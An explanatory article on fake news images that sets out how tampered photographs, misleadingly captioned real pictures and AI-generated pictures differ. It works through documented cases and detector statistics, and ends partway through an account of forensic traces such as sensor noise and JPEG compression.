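# Fake images in news: tampered photographs, misleading context and GAN-generated pictures

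## The three kinds of fake news image

A fake news image is a picture that, together with its caption or the post around it, gives a false account of an event. Someone pasted Vladimir Putin into the middle seat at a G-20 summit, so that the other leaders seemed deep in discussion around him. Someone else passed off a photograph of a 2009 air crash in New York as the wreck of Malaysia Airlines flight MH370, which disappeared in 2014. In October 2026, a picture went viral of an elderly French couple in their underwear, supposedly robbed during riots. The picture came from an AI tool, according to Full Fact's *Photo of elderly French couple ‘stripped and robbed’ during riots is AI* (2026).

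The Putin picture is a tampered photograph, meaning that someone altered its content after it was taken. The MH370 picture is an example of misleading context, a real picture presented with a false time, place, identity or meaning. The picture of the French couple is a generated picture, made by a trained model.

The difference matters most to the people who check these images. A pasted figure leaves marks in the file, and the unaltered original usually exists somewhere. The crash photograph has no such marks, but a reverse image search, which finds web pages showing the same or similar pictures, may expose it by turning up an earlier publication. For the French couple there is no original and no earlier event, so a checker has to look for signs of the generator or for details that cannot be right.

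### Two questions

*Exploring the Role of Visual Content in Fake News Detection* (Cao, Qi and colleagues, 2020), the source of the Putin and MH370 examples, defines fake news as a post whose multimedia content "does not faithfully represent the event that it refers to". This definition covers a genuine photograph paired with an event it doesn't show, whether or not the poster meant to deceive. An earlier paper by most of the same group, *Exploiting Multi-domain Visual Information for Fake News Detection* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2019), calls any image attached to an intentionally and verifiably false post a fake-news image. That would include an official portrait above an invented story about the sitter's arrest, even though only the text is misleading.

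The cases that fall under the 2020 definition differ in whether someone changed or synthesised the pixels, the small coloured squares that make up a digital picture, and in whether the caption is true of the picture. An unaltered photograph with a true caption is ordinary news photography, but a false caption makes it a case of misleading context. A montage that its maker labels as a montage deceives no one. An altered or synthesised picture becomes a fake when someone posts it, openly or by saying nothing, as a record of the event. It is a tampered photograph if it began in a camera and a generated picture if it did not.

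The question about pixels needs a limit, since newsrooms routinely brighten and colour-correct photographs. Poynter, a journalism institute, has pointed out that proposed bans on AI images in elections run into this difficulty. In *AMMEBA*, Dufour, Pathak and colleagues (2024) use a workable rule, counting an alteration only if it bears on the false claim and looks as though it belongs to the scene. The rule excludes brightening a photograph. It also excludes typing a slogan across the top, because no viewer would think the slogan was part of the scene.

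### Where researchers draw the lines

Qi and colleagues used only two of these kinds, tampered and misleading, and had no category for generated pictures. They were training a neural network to judge from the picture alone whether it came from a fake or a real news post, and finer classes would have added little to that task.

A year later Cao and colleagues did include generated pictures, but put them in the same class as tampered ones, which makes sense if the next step is to examine the pixels. They split the remaining pictures into those from another event, such as the MH370 photograph, and real pictures of the right event with a false claim attached. Their example of the latter is a photograph of Hillary Clinton stumbling, which posters presented as evidence of failing health. The split is useful because a reverse image search can quickly disprove the MH370 claim, but would only confirm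 that the Clinton photograph shows the right woman on the right day. Finding the picture's origin can't refute the false inference about her health.

*AMMEBA*, a survey by Google researchers and fact-checking organisations, uses a large sample of published fact checks that trained raters labelled by hand. Its top-level types are content manipulation, meaning altered or synthesised pixels; context manipulation, meaning a false statement about what the image shows, where it comes from or what it is; and text-based images, where the claim is in the text and the picture behind it does not matter. The types can overlap. Raters also recorded which part of the context was false (date, location, identity or circumstance), which is useful for building tools because a wrong date and a wrong name require different searches.

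*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) comes closest to using the three kinds described here. Its dataset, CONVEX, labels posts on X as miscaptioned, edited or AI-generated, based on the corrections that users write and rate in the platform's Community Notes system. Software assigned the labels by searching each note for phrases such as "reused photo" or "photoshopped" and then querying a vision-language model (one that takes pictures and text together and answers in text). When the two results disagreed, it queried the model again and took a majority vote. The researchers checked 100 image posts of each kind by hand and agreed with 91 to 95 percent of the labels.

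At the other extreme, *Multilingual MultiModal Misinformation* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2026) lists 25 mechanisms by which a picture and a text mislead together. It separates a mismatch (wrong person, time, place or event) from a slanted reading of a picture that the poster identifies correctly, as in the Clinton case. It also has a "decorative" class for the harmless portrait above a false story. Such detailed categories are hard to apply consistently. When two of the researchers labelled the same sample of about a hundred posts, they chose the same main mechanism 65 percent of the time and the same sub-mechanism 57 percent of the time. These figures compare two experts, while the CONVEX figures compare software with a person, so they are not exactly comparable. Still, three broad kinds seem to be about as fine as a scheme can get before people often disagree.

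Other schemes include the sender's purpose. Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan's *Information Disorder*, a 2017 report for the Council of Europe, separates intentional from accidental harm and also lists types of content, from satire to fabrication. In *Una nueva taxonomía del uso de la imagen*, Gómez-de-Ágreda, Feijóo and Salazar-García (2021) classify images by both the degree of manipulation and the manipulator's aim. Purpose matters to a court or a regulator. Borenstein and colleagues deliberately left it out because, they argue, nobody can reliably infer intent from a post. The MH370 photograph supports their reasoning, since the person who first mislabelled it may have been lying, while thousands who passed it on probably believed it.

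| Scheme | Its kinds | Where a generated picture goes | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wardle and Derakhshan | Types of content from satire to fabrication, plus intent | No class of its own | Questions of responsibility and policy |
| Qi and colleagues | Tampered; misleading | Nowhere | Training a model on the picture alone |
| Cao and colleagues | Tampered or generated; real picture of another event; real picture of the right event with a false claim | With tampered pictures | Deciding whether to examine the pixels, the origin or the claim |
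| Dufour and colleagues | Content, context and text-based manipulation, with overlaps | A subtype of content manipulation | Designing tools for particular tricks |
| Chrysidis and colleagues | Miscaptioned; edited; AI-generated | A class of its own | Following change from month to month |
| Borenstein and colleagues | 25 mechanisms, among them false denial | Under "fake image", beside forgeries and staged scenes | Matching a countermeasure to a form of deceit |

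Fact-checkers have their own vocabulary, MediaReview, a set of tags they attach to published checks so that search engines and platforms can read the verdict. It grew out of a *Washington Post* guide to manipulated video, which the Reporters' Lab and its partners extended to images (Reporters' Lab, *MediaReview*, 2022). The list of codes, *MediaManipulationRatingEnumeration*, has six entries, including one for original media and one for satire. Checkers rate an image as it was shared in a particular place, so the same file can be "original" in one post and "missing context" in another.

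### Cases between the kinds

Classification schemes disagree about photographs of staged scenes. Cao and colleagues group them with pictures from unrelated events, while Borenstein and colleagues class them as fake images, alongside AI output. Under the two questions, a staged photograph counts as misleading context, because the camera recorded what was in front of it and the caption misdescribes the scene. This classification is also practical, because tests for altered or generated pixels will not detect staging.

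Screenshots are harder to classify. A screenshot can faithfully copy a real post, show a real article that its publisher has since corrected, or come from a website that generates fake posts on request. *AMMEBA* treats "screenshot" as a type of image, separate from the type of manipulation, which seems right. Schema.org gives a screenshot of an invented tweet as an example of a staged image (*StagedContent*), while Borenstein and colleagues call it a forgery.

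Forged documents fit the three kinds worst of all. A court filing typed under a copied letterhead was never a photograph, and it need not involve a trained model. Dufour and colleagues give fake official documents their own category. Often the useful check is to search the archive that supposedly holds the original, rather than to examine the image. In September 2026 a post on X carried a fake picture of the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, posing with Jeffrey Epstein. Early versions bore case and document numbers, as if the picture came from the US Justice Department's Epstein files. Lead Stories' *Image Is NOT Real Photo Of Merz And Epstein* (2026) reports that the earliest versions held an invisible watermark pointing to Google's AI, and that the numbers matched nothing in the department's library. The picture was both AI-generated and a forged record.

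A growing number of photographs edited with AI fall between the tampered and generated kinds. A TikTok post of October 2026 showed Donald Trump walking with John F. Kennedy Jr., who died in 1999. The original, published in June 2025, shows Trump alone. The headline of Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Showing Donald Trump Walking With JFK Jr. Is AI-Generated* (2026) classes the picture as generated, as would *AMMEBA*, whose AI class includes images that a model made "in whole or in part". But in most ways that matter, the case is like the Putin picture, because someone added a second man to a genuine photograph and finding the original settles the question. "Tampered photograph" is therefore the better label, with AI mentioned as the tool. The detectors in the case gave at least a 99 percent likelihood that the picture contained AI-generated content, which was correct but did not show which part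 of the scene was real.

### False denial

Calling a real picture fake can also mislead people. In August 2024, Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated. The Harris campaign told NPR that a staff member had taken it and that nobody had modified it with AI (Michigan Public, 2024). In 2018, the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron had used the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that liars get from the existence of convincing fakes.

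Borenstein and colleagues put false claims that a genuine photograph is fake in a separate class, "deny authenticity", as Douglas McCulloh's 2022 framework for lying with photographs had done. Under the two questions, these claims belong with misleading context, because the pixels are untouched and the accompanying statement is false. The separate class is still useful because refuting them takes different evidence. A checker can refute a false caption by showing where the picture really comes from, but to refute a false denial the checker has to prove that the picture is genuine, by finding the photographer, the original file or independent footage of the same moment.

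Fstoppers' *Photojournalism Can't Fight AI Disinformation Alone* describes two kinds of falsehood that followed the fatal shooting of Alex Pretti, who had a phone in his hand. A retired general shared an AI-altered picture in which the phone had become a gun. When authentic video then appeared of Pretti kicking a tail light off a federal vehicle eleven days before he died, many users dismissed it as AI. Longer footage from the day of that incident, posted well before the shooting, supported the video.

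People who deny that a photograph is real now present supposed evidence. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026), which covers the war between Iran, Israel and the United States, reproduces an image that purports to be a heatmap analysis of a photograph from Iran. A heatmap is the coloured overlay that some detectors use to mark suspicious areas. The image looks like a laboratory result, and few readers can tell whether it is one.

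### "GAN-generated"

The phrase "GAN-generated picture" dates from about 2019. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, is a pair of neural networks trained against each other, one making pictures and one judging them, and it was then the leading way to produce a realistic face. In 2020 Cao and colleagues singled out GANs as the main threat, mostly because of altered faces of celebrities rather than wholly invented scenes. By 2026 Chrysidis and colleagues connected surges in AI pictures on X with DALL-E 3, the image generator in GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. DALL-E 3 is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, and GANs are no longer the main technology behind popular generators. People who still use the old phrase usually mean any generated picture, but in a research paper it is worth taking literally, because a detector trained on GAN pictures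 may recognize only those.

### Pixels, files and detector scores

A pixel is usually three numbers between 0 and 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue. A twelve-megapixel phone photograph therefore holds 36 million numbers, too many to send around uncompressed. JPEG, the common way of compressing photographs, divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a mixture of 64 standard patterns, from completely flat to finely chequered. It then rounds off the amount of each pattern, generally more coarsely for the fine ones. This rounding permanently removes detail, though the loss is hardly visible.

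Each time someone downloads a picture, edits it and uploads it again, the rounding is repeated, and eventually the edges of the blocks show. Qi and colleagues argue that misleading pictures are old and much reposted, so they show this damage more than fresh news photographs do. The damage is a fair hint that a picture is misleading but weak proof, because a genuine photograph that goes viral is damaged in the same way.

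Image files also carry metadata, text that records details such as when, where and on what device a picture was taken. Fact-checkers use it when it is available, but Cao and colleagues note that social media platforms usually remove it when they process uploads, so the copies that most need checking tend to lack it.

Automatic detectors are classifiers, programs that sort inputs into classes. A typical one gives each picture a score, say from 0 to 1, and flags everything above a threshold. Suppose three fakes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three genuine photographs score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags two of the three fakes, a true positive rate of 67 percent, and one of the three genuine photographs, a false positive rate of 33 percent. Raising the threshold to 0.85 means it flags no genuine photographs but catches only one fake.

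AUC, the area under the curve, measures how well the scores separate fake from genuine pictures without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine picture. In the example there are nine such pairs and the fake scores higher in seven, so the AUC is 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A high AUC does not guarantee good decisions, because someone still has to choose a threshold, and one that suited the test pictures may flag half of another collection.

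False positive rates are easy to misread when the test is small. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, an audit for the company NewsGuard, found that five detectors together called authentic images AI-generated 13.33 percent of the time. PhotoWorkout's *Guilty Until Proven Innocent* reports that this figure came from 15 genuine news photographs. The worst tool flagged six of them, the next flagged three, a third flagged one and two flagged none, which makes ten errors in 75 verdicts. The audit is strong evidence against the worst tool but rather thin evidence for the best two, because a tool that wrongly flags 18 percent of genuine photographs would still make no mistakes on a set of 15 about one time in twenty.

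The probability that a flagged image is fake also depends on how common fakes are. If a picture desk received 1,000 images, 50 of them generated, a detector with a true positive rate of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent would flag 45 generated pictures and 95 genuine ones, so about two flags in three would be wrong. A program that labelled every picture genuine would be 95 percent accurate on the same images but catch no fakes, so accuracy is not very informative without the proportion of fakes.

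## Documented cases: how the fakes were made and exposed

Detectors that give a score have exposed few famous fakes. More often, someone noticed a detail that could not be right or found an older copy of the picture.

### Tampered photographs

The picture of Putin at the G20 was made from a genuine photograph that Kayhan Ozer took for Getty Images in Hamburg on 7 July 2017. In the original, Donald Trump and the Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, talk across an empty chair at Britain's place at the table. Someone pasted Putin into the chair, behind a Russian nameplate. Forensic researchers call pasting in part of another picture "splicing". The BBC's *Vladimir Putin* points out that the forger also gave Angela Merkel a Ribbon of St George, a Russian military symbol.

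The earliest poster the BBC names is Dmitry Puchkov, a Russian known for translating pirated films, who put the picture on Instagram on 8 July. Vladimir Soloviev, a pro-Kremlin television host, reposted it with the comment "better than a thousand words". He soon deleted the post and said he had known all along it was a gag, according to the Russian news site Meduza (2017). Parker Molloy tweeted the picture in English with lyrics from *Grease*. About 24,000 people shared the tweet, and Molloy deleted it because some of them took it seriously.

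The fake was easy to expose because Getty had published the original photograph with a caption naming the people in it. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News later used the original to debunk a version with Imran Khan in the chair.

On 5 August 2006, news websites carried a Reuters photograph by the Lebanese freelancer Adnan Hajj, showing Beirut after an Israeli air raid. The raid and the fires were real, but the smoke in the picture was thicker than it had really been. The New York Sun's *Reuters Yanks Doctored Photograph* reports that Charles Johnson, a web designer who ran the blog Little Green Footballs, pointed to "repeating patterns in the smoke" and to duplicated buildings, and blamed Photoshop's clone tool. The tool copies one patch of a picture over another, an edit known as copy-move. The first people to doubt the photograph did not have the original, which made the fake harder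 to expose. But real smoke does not form identical shapes, so the repeats were good evidence on their own.

A Reuters photographer in Canada read the blog and alerted his editors, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The agency withdrew the picture on the Sunday and released the unaltered one. Hajj denied deliberately manipulating it. He said he had been trying to remove dust marks and had made mistakes because of bad lighting, the NZ Herald reported. That explanation became harder to believe when Reuters found a second altered photograph, of an Israeli F-16 over southern Lebanon, in which one flare had become three. Reuters then removed all 920 of Hajj's pictures from its database, according to Press Gazette's *Reuters says second Lebanon picture was faked* (2006).

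Twenty years later, on 22 January 2026, the White House account on X posted an altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, that showed her sobbing as an officer led her away. Federal agents had arrested her over a protest at a church in St Paul, Minnesota. In the version that the Homeland Security Secretary, Kristi Noem, had posted 33 minutes earlier, Armstrong's face is composed. *FAKE Photo Shows Activist Nekima Levy Armstrong Crying During Arrest* (Thompson, 2026) overlaid the two pictures and found that the background, the officer's body and the pixelated blur over his face all matched. The blur was itself an edit, and a separate shot from the same moment would be very unlikely to have an identical one. The White House version therefore almost certainly came from the file Noem posted or from the same blurred master.

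When Thompson asked whether the White House had altered the picture, a deputy communications director did not deny it and replied with a post that included the line "The memes will continue." Fortune (2026) reported that Armstrong released her own video of the arrest the next day.

The tool used to change her face is less certain. Some image generators hide a watermark in the pixels that matching software can read. According to The Intercept (2026), a check for Google's watermark, SynthID, at first indicated that someone had used Google's AI tools on the photograph, but later checks gave different results. The evidence that the picture was fake did not depend on these checks, because Noem's post was public.

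### Real photographs, false accounts

When flight MH370 vanished in March 2014, there was no wreck to photograph, so hoaxers used pictures of other wrecks. The most familiar one shows an airliner in the water. Travelstart, a travel company whose blog collected MH370 hoaxes two weeks after the disappearance, identified it as US Airways flight 1549, which ditched in the Hudson River in 2009 with no deaths. A travel blog is a weak source, but Cao and colleagues also trace their MH370 example to a 2009 crash in New York, and news coverage had made the Hudson ditching famous.

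Some people spread such pictures to get clicks. The fact-checking site Snopes collected Facebook posts from that month in which a snapshot of a floating airliner advertised a breaking-news video of the find, but the link led to no video.

Misleading images of the missing flight MH370 kept circulating after the first search ended. Full Fact's *Image of plane underwater doesn’t show missing MH370* covers a picture in a tweet that more than 15,000 accounts shared. It shows a Lockheed TriStar deliberately sunk off Jordan in 2019 to create a diving site, and Full Fact matched it to a video from a local diving centre. Another post, which the Australian news agency AAP examined in *Fate of flight MH370 remains a mystery despite hoax social media posts*, combined several misleading images. One had been on a scuba website since 2013, the year before the flight disappeared. Another, of a diver apparently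 recovering a body, came from a training exercise. A third showed signs of AI generation, with gibberish lettering on the fuselage and people standing on the surface of the sea.

The 2013 date is about as strong as evidence gets in this field, because a picture published before an event cannot show that event, whether or not its pixels show tampering. But if the oldest copy a search finds is from the day after the event, the picture may still be from somewhere else.

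The date of a photograph of Hillary Clinton on some stairs disproved only part of the claim made about it. Clinton slipped on her way into a charity building in North Charleston, South Carolina, on 24 February 2016, and Reuters and Getty both published pictures immediately. The pictures got little attention until a Saturday in August, when pro-Trump Twitter accounts began reposting them as proof that she had trouble walking. The Drudge Report, a widely read conservative site, then took them up (CNN, 2016). Some conservative media had doubted her health since a scare in 2012, and the pictures seemed to support those doubts.

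Snopes noted that the photographs of Hillary Clinton being helped up stairs were more than five months old, so they were not new evidence about her health. Getty's original caption said she had slipped. *Photo of Clinton Being Helped Up Stairs Goes Viral* (2016), from the conservative outlet TheBlaze, made the same correction by quoting the caption with its date and place. With this context, the photograph was no longer evidence that she was ill, though the correction could not show that she was well.

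A meme from the other political side used much the same method against Trump the following year. It showed him without notes at the G7 summit in Italy in May 2017, implying that he sat through such meetings unprepared. The photograph, date and place were real, but according to Snopes' *Does Donald Trump Sit Through Meetings of World Leaders Without Notes?* (2017), the picture showed one moment from a longer meeting in which he did use notes.

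### Generated pictures

Satter's *Experts* (2019), an Associated Press investigation, established that Katie Jones, who was making connections on LinkedIn in the spring of 2019, did not exist. Her profile presented her as a woman in her thirties with copper-coloured hair who worked as a Russia and Eurasia fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Her 52 connections included a deputy assistant secretary of state and an economist under consideration for the Federal Reserve's board.

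Jones first came under suspicion because of her claimed job. Keir Giles, a Russia specialist at Chatham House in London, received an invitation from her and reasoned that he ought to have heard of a colleague in that post. The think tank where she said she worked told Satter that it employed nobody of that name, and the University of Michigan could find no record of the degrees she claimed. Mario Klingemann, an artist who had looked at tens of thousands of generated faces, was convinced that her portrait was one. Hao Li, who ran a graphics laboratory at the University of Southern California, listed inconsistencies around the eyes, a glow around the hair and smudges on the left cheek, and called it a typical GAN picture. The security company Sophos reported that a third analyst counted more than 15 such markers.

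These expert opinions are good, but nobody found who made the file or which program produced it, so the evidence that Jones was invented is stronger than the evidence that a GAN generated her portrait. Her purpose is also unknown. Several people Satter consulted thought the profile was typical of espionage. The NATO-linked research centre NATO StratCom COE (2019) notes that none of the contacts he interviewed admitted to receiving a direct message from her, and suggests that the profile may have been exposed too early. The portrait was used to fake an identity, not a news event, but it is one of the earliest well-documented cases of a GAN face deceiving people outside a laboratory.

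By 2023 image generators could produce whole scenes. A picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket, made with Midjourney, spread widely that March, and many people took it for a photograph.

On 3 January 2026 American forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to the United States. Within days a fake picture was circulating that showed four people in military fatigues, their faces blurred, leading him from a white aeroplane. Euronews (2026) found it in Spanish, Italian, French and Polish posts. The official account of Chega, a far-right Portuguese party, shared it, and so did a Polish member of the European Parliament. Several online media outlets presented it as real.

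Full Fact ran various copies of an image through Google's reverse image search, which labelled some of them as made with Google AI because they contained a SynthID watermark. Other, almost identical copies were not labelled. Cropping, a filter or photographing a screen could explain the difference, and the forensic researcher Hany Farid told Full Fact that heavy editing can destroy the watermark. PolitiFact looked for uncropped copies of a Maduro picture before checking for the watermark. A positive result doesn't show whether AI produced the whole image or changed part of a real one.

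Full Fact therefore used other evidence as well. The X account that posted the earliest copy it could find claimed to have made the picture with AI. Siwei Lyu, another forensic researcher, pointed to odd reflections and textures. The strongest evidence was genuine footage of the same arrival, at night, which showed Maduro in blue clothing and surrounded by people in black jackets. In the fake he wears a white shirt and a dark jacket.

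There was no genuine footage to compare with the Paris picture. On the evening of 17 October 2026, during the riots, the police consultant Dominique Rizet said on the French news channel BFMTV that he had just read a police message about an 80-year-old couple who had been robbed and left almost naked in Place de la République. He had not seen the robbery himself, and Lead Stories could trace the story no further (*FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing*, 2026). Summers writes in *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake* that the Paris prosecutor's office had no report of such an attack.

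An Israeli account posted the picture on X that day, flagged as AI content. The post placed the couple near the presidential palace, which is in another part of the city. The director of the news site behind it told the BBC that her team had made the picture with ChatGPT, without a reference image. Other accounts then shared it without the flag. One of them, WarMonitor3, described it the next day as a photograph of police helping the couple.

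Both the SynthID checker and OpenAI's verification tool traced the file to OpenAI's software. The image also has visible mistakes. Two men speaking to the couple share one pair of legs, and the woman's left hand is distorted. *No, esta imagen de una pareja de ancianos semidesnudos* (2026), from Spain's Maldita.es, identifies two heads with no bodies. A bollard in the foreground is not a Parisian type. The admission is the most informative evidence because only it establishes that the image was not made by altering a photograph.

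### When there is no original to find

An earlier or unaltered picture settled the Putin, Beirut, Armstrong and Hudson airliner cases, and anyone could see the difference without trusting an expert. A generated picture has no such original, but failing to find one proves very little, because a photograph taken an hour ago has no older copy either.

Searching for a picture's earliest copy is still worthwhile. The earliest copy of the Maduro picture led to an account that said it had used AI, and the earliest copy of the Paris picture carried a flag that the reposts had lost. In both cases the maker had more or less owned up in public, and the false claim arose when other people passed the picture on. The method won't work on a forger who wants to deceive and keeps quiet, like Katie Jones's maker, who never answered Satter's messages.

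Watermarks are the closest substitute for an original. Finding one is strong evidence that an AI tool was used on the file, but not finding one is only weak evidence that none was, as the Maduro copies show. Looking for visual mistakes is generally an even weaker method, because checkers tend to list them after something else has made them suspicious, and a genuine photograph that has been reposted many times can also look odd.

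Proving a picture false does not prove that the event it shows never happened. Maduro really was flown to the United States under guard. When the fact checks appeared, it was still unconfirmed whether anyone had robbed an elderly couple in Place de la République, and the fake did not make a robbery any less likely.

A single event can attract more than one kind of fake. After Maduro's capture, the fact-checking site Misbar (2026) found that the false pictures of his arrest were AI images and a misattributed old photograph. Lee and Summers, in *Fake footage of French riots spreads online*, found the same mixture in October, with AI-generated material alongside old footage from unrelated events. A checker who looked only for AI would miss the old material.

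News outlets sometimes run a fake after it has been exposed. In January 2026 a Colombian fact-checker showed that a picture of Maduro in a solitary cell was AI-generated. Annie Lab (2026), a Hong Kong fact-checking project, found that several Taiwanese news outlets ran it as real in March.

### Fakes that nobody caught

These cases don't show how common each kind of fake is. Fact-checkers choose pictures that are spreading fast or that readers ask about, and only some of those become famous. Someone could pick nine cases, three of each kind, whether generated pictures made up 5 percent of fakes or 50 percent.

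Documented cases also over-represent bad forgeries. CJR (2006), an American journalism review, remarked that Hajj was not particularly adept with Photoshop, and about a hundred bloggers seized on the clumsy repetition. He had worked for Reuters since 1993. The agency withdrew his whole archive as a precaution, which does not mean that the other pictures were altered, but its editors had already passed the flare photograph without objection. If Hajj had altered them more carefully, both pictures might have gone undetected.

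Something similar applies to AI pictures. Watermark tools can find only the marks that companies add, and the SynthID checker that Lead Stories used covers Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. If a generator leaves no mark, the person who posts the picture keeps quiet about it, and nobody else filmed the event it claims to show, the picture would escape nearly every check that worked on the pictures of Maduro and the Paris couple. Fact-checkers' archives can't show how many such pictures there are.

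## Theory: the traces that editing leaves in a photograph

A camera produces a photograph's pixel values in a fixed series of steps, and each step leaves regular patterns that are usually too faint to see. Altering part of the picture tends to break these patterns there. In the Putin and Armstrong cases, checkers could compare the fake with the original. The methods described here are for cases where nobody can find the original, and most of them date from before AI editing.

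### From the sensor to the file

Light passes through the lens onto the sensor, a grid with one light detector for each pixel. The detectors vary slightly in size and silicon, so some always register a little too much light and others too little. This fixed unevenness is called photo-response non-uniformity, or PRNU. The sensor also adds random noise, which changes from shot to shot.

Each pixel on a camera sensor measures only how much light it receives, so manufacturers cover the sensor with a mosaic of red, green and blue filters. In the common Bayer layout, each square of four pixels has two green filters, one red and one blue. The camera calculates the two missing colours at each pixel from the surrounding pixels, which is called colour interpolation. In a twelve-megapixel photograph, the camera measures 12 million of the 36 million colour values and calculates the other 24 million.

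The camera then adjusts the colours, usually sharpens the picture and saves it as a JPEG. For each of JPEG's 64 patterns, the software divides the amount of the pattern by a whole number, the quantisation step, and rounds the result. With a step of 7, an amount of 10 becomes 1.43, which rounds to 1. A program that opens the file multiplies that 1 by 7 and gets 7 instead of 10. Lower quality settings use larger steps, which round more coarsely. The file's header lists the steps from the latest save but not those from earlier saves, as *Block-level Double JPEG Compression Detection for Image Forgery Localization* (2020) points out.

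### How people alter a photograph

To splice a person into a scene, an editor opens both pictures in a program such as Photoshop or the free GIMP, cuts out the person and pastes them into the scene. The editor usually then has to resize or rotate the cut-out, match its brightness and colour to the surroundings and blur its edge. Copy-move, which pastes a patch of a picture elsewhere in the same picture, is easier to hide because the patch already has matching colours and grain. In one example from *A Survey of Detection and Mitigation for Fake Images on Social Media* (2023), someone copied a white car from the left side of a road to the right.

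To remove an object, a forger extends the background over it, traditionally by copying many small patches from around it. To change lettering, a forger covers the old characters with background and types new ones in a similar font, or copies characters from elsewhere in the picture. Infosec Institute's *Photo forensics* describes a supposedly winning lottery ticket on which analysis revealed an inserted "4" in two of the numbers and changes to both copies of "23".

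AI fill now does most of the finishing work. The user marks an area and types what should be there, and a model generates pixels that match the light, perspective and edges. Verdoliva (2020) noted in the review *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* that such methods need no manual editing except perhaps some touching up afterwards. Because the model generates the new pixels, an examiner may find no repeated patches and no source photograph for the added object. Some newer tools regenerate the whole picture even when the user asks for one small change. The background then loses the camera's patterns too, so the examiner has no untouched area to compare with the altered part.

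### Sensor noise

PRNU is useful to an examiner because it differs between cameras, even two of the same model, and stays much the same for years. In simplified form, the model in Fridrich, in *Sensor Defects in Digital Image Forensic*, is

I = I0 + I0·K + noise

where I0 is the light that reached a pixel, K is that pixel's fixed error as a fraction, and I is the number in the picture. A pixel with K = 0.01 records 202 instead of 200 in a bright area. In a dark area it records 10.1 instead of 10, which rounds back to 10. The whole set of K values is the camera's fingerprint.

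To estimate K, an examiner takes pictures from the camera and runs each through a filter that removes noise. Subtracting the filtered picture from the original leaves a residual, W, which contains the fingerprint and a good deal of other noise. The estimate for each pixel is the sum of W·I over all the pictures, divided by the sum of I², where I is the pixel's brightness. This gives bright pictures more weight, because the fingerprint is stronger in them. Suppose the true K is 0.01 and the residuals are 3 at brightness 200 and −0.5 at brightness 50. The formula gives 575/42,500, or about 0.0135, while averaging 3/200 and −0.5/50 gives 0.0025, which is much further off. According to Fridrich, as few as 20 ordinary pictures can be enough, or about half as many of plain sky.

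The examiner then measures the correlation between the fingerprint, multiplied by the picture's brightness, and the residual of the suspect picture. A correlation of 1 means the two patterns match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Even real matches score very low. Farid (2015), in *Photo Forensics*, estimated the fingerprint of his own iPhone and got a correlation of only 0.073 with a picture the phone had taken. For 100,000 pictures of the same size from the photo-sharing site Flickr, the median correlation was 0.0056 and the highest was 0.0428, so 0.073 was enough to link the picture to the phone.

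In *Detecting Digital Image Forgeries Using Sensor Pattern Noise*, Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan (2006) identified the forged region of a picture as the one that lacks the camera's fingerprint. An examiner slides a window across the picture and computes the correlation between its noise and the fingerprint at each position. The window can't be very small, because the correlation for unrelated noise varies by chance by roughly one divided by the square root of the number of pixels. That is about 0.016 for a window of 64 by 64 pixels. For a window that just fits an altered digit 20 pixels across, it is 0.05, and a true match of 0.07 would hardly stand out.

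Unaltered areas can also have a low correlation. Dark areas carry little of the fingerprint, overexposed ones may carry none, and in grass or hair the filter leaves so much of the scene in the residual that it hides the fingerprint. Fridrich therefore uses each block's brightness and texture to predict the correlation it would have if unaltered. If that prediction is low, the method does not mark the block as altered. In one demonstration, someone had used Photoshop to cover a girl with pieces of the house wall behind her, and the method found the covered area even after the image was compressed further.

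The test needs the camera or other pictures that certainly came from it. A picture desk might have those for a photographer it knows but not for an anonymous account. *Forensic Camera Identification* (2024) cites a small study in which changing the ISO setting, which controls sensitivity to light, changed the correlations. Some cameras also correct lens distortion internally, which shifts the pattern by an amount that depends on the zoom.

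The test does not detect two kinds of forgery. One is recolouring, such as Fridrich's example of turning an ordinary stain into a blood stain, which leaves the fingerprint in place. In the other, a forger estimates the fingerprint of someone's camera from photographs they have posted online, then adds it to a picture from another camera so that the person appears to have taken it.

### Colour interpolation and uneven noise

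Suppose a pixel under a red filter has four green neighbours with values of 100, 104, 98 and 102. A simple camera would fill in the pixel's green value as their average, 101. Real cameras use more elaborate formulas, but the interpolated values are still easier to predict from their neighbours than the measured values are. In the green channel, measured and interpolated values alternate like the squares of a chessboard.

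In 2005 Popescu and Farid published one of the first tests of this pattern, based on a simple linear model, according to Verdoliva. A program predicts each value from those around it and checks whether the errors rise and fall regularly. A patch from another camera model may have a different pattern, and a patch that was resized or blurred may have none. But an unresized patch from the same model, pasted at a random position, has a one in four chance of lining up with the mosaic of two by two pixels, in which case the test would find nothing.

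The lens also leaves a trace. It bends different colours by slightly different amounts, so the red, green and blue versions of the picture don't line up exactly. An object pasted in from another photograph can have its colours misaligned in a direction that doesn't match the rest of the picture.

The overall level of noise is easier to measure because this requires no knowledge of the camera. A figure cut from a grainy night photograph may look too grainy when pasted into a picture taken at noon. But a gravel path also looks noisier than a smooth wall, and Verdoliva warns that noise intensity alone can easily mislead. It is safer to compare the patterns in the residual, which reflect the camera's processing, and to test one suspect area against the rest of the picture, though the examiner first needs a reason to suspect that area.

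### Two rounds of JPEG rounding

Editors usually start from a JPEG and save the result as another JPEG. The compression therefore rounds the background data twice, which leaves a pattern an examiner can predict exactly.

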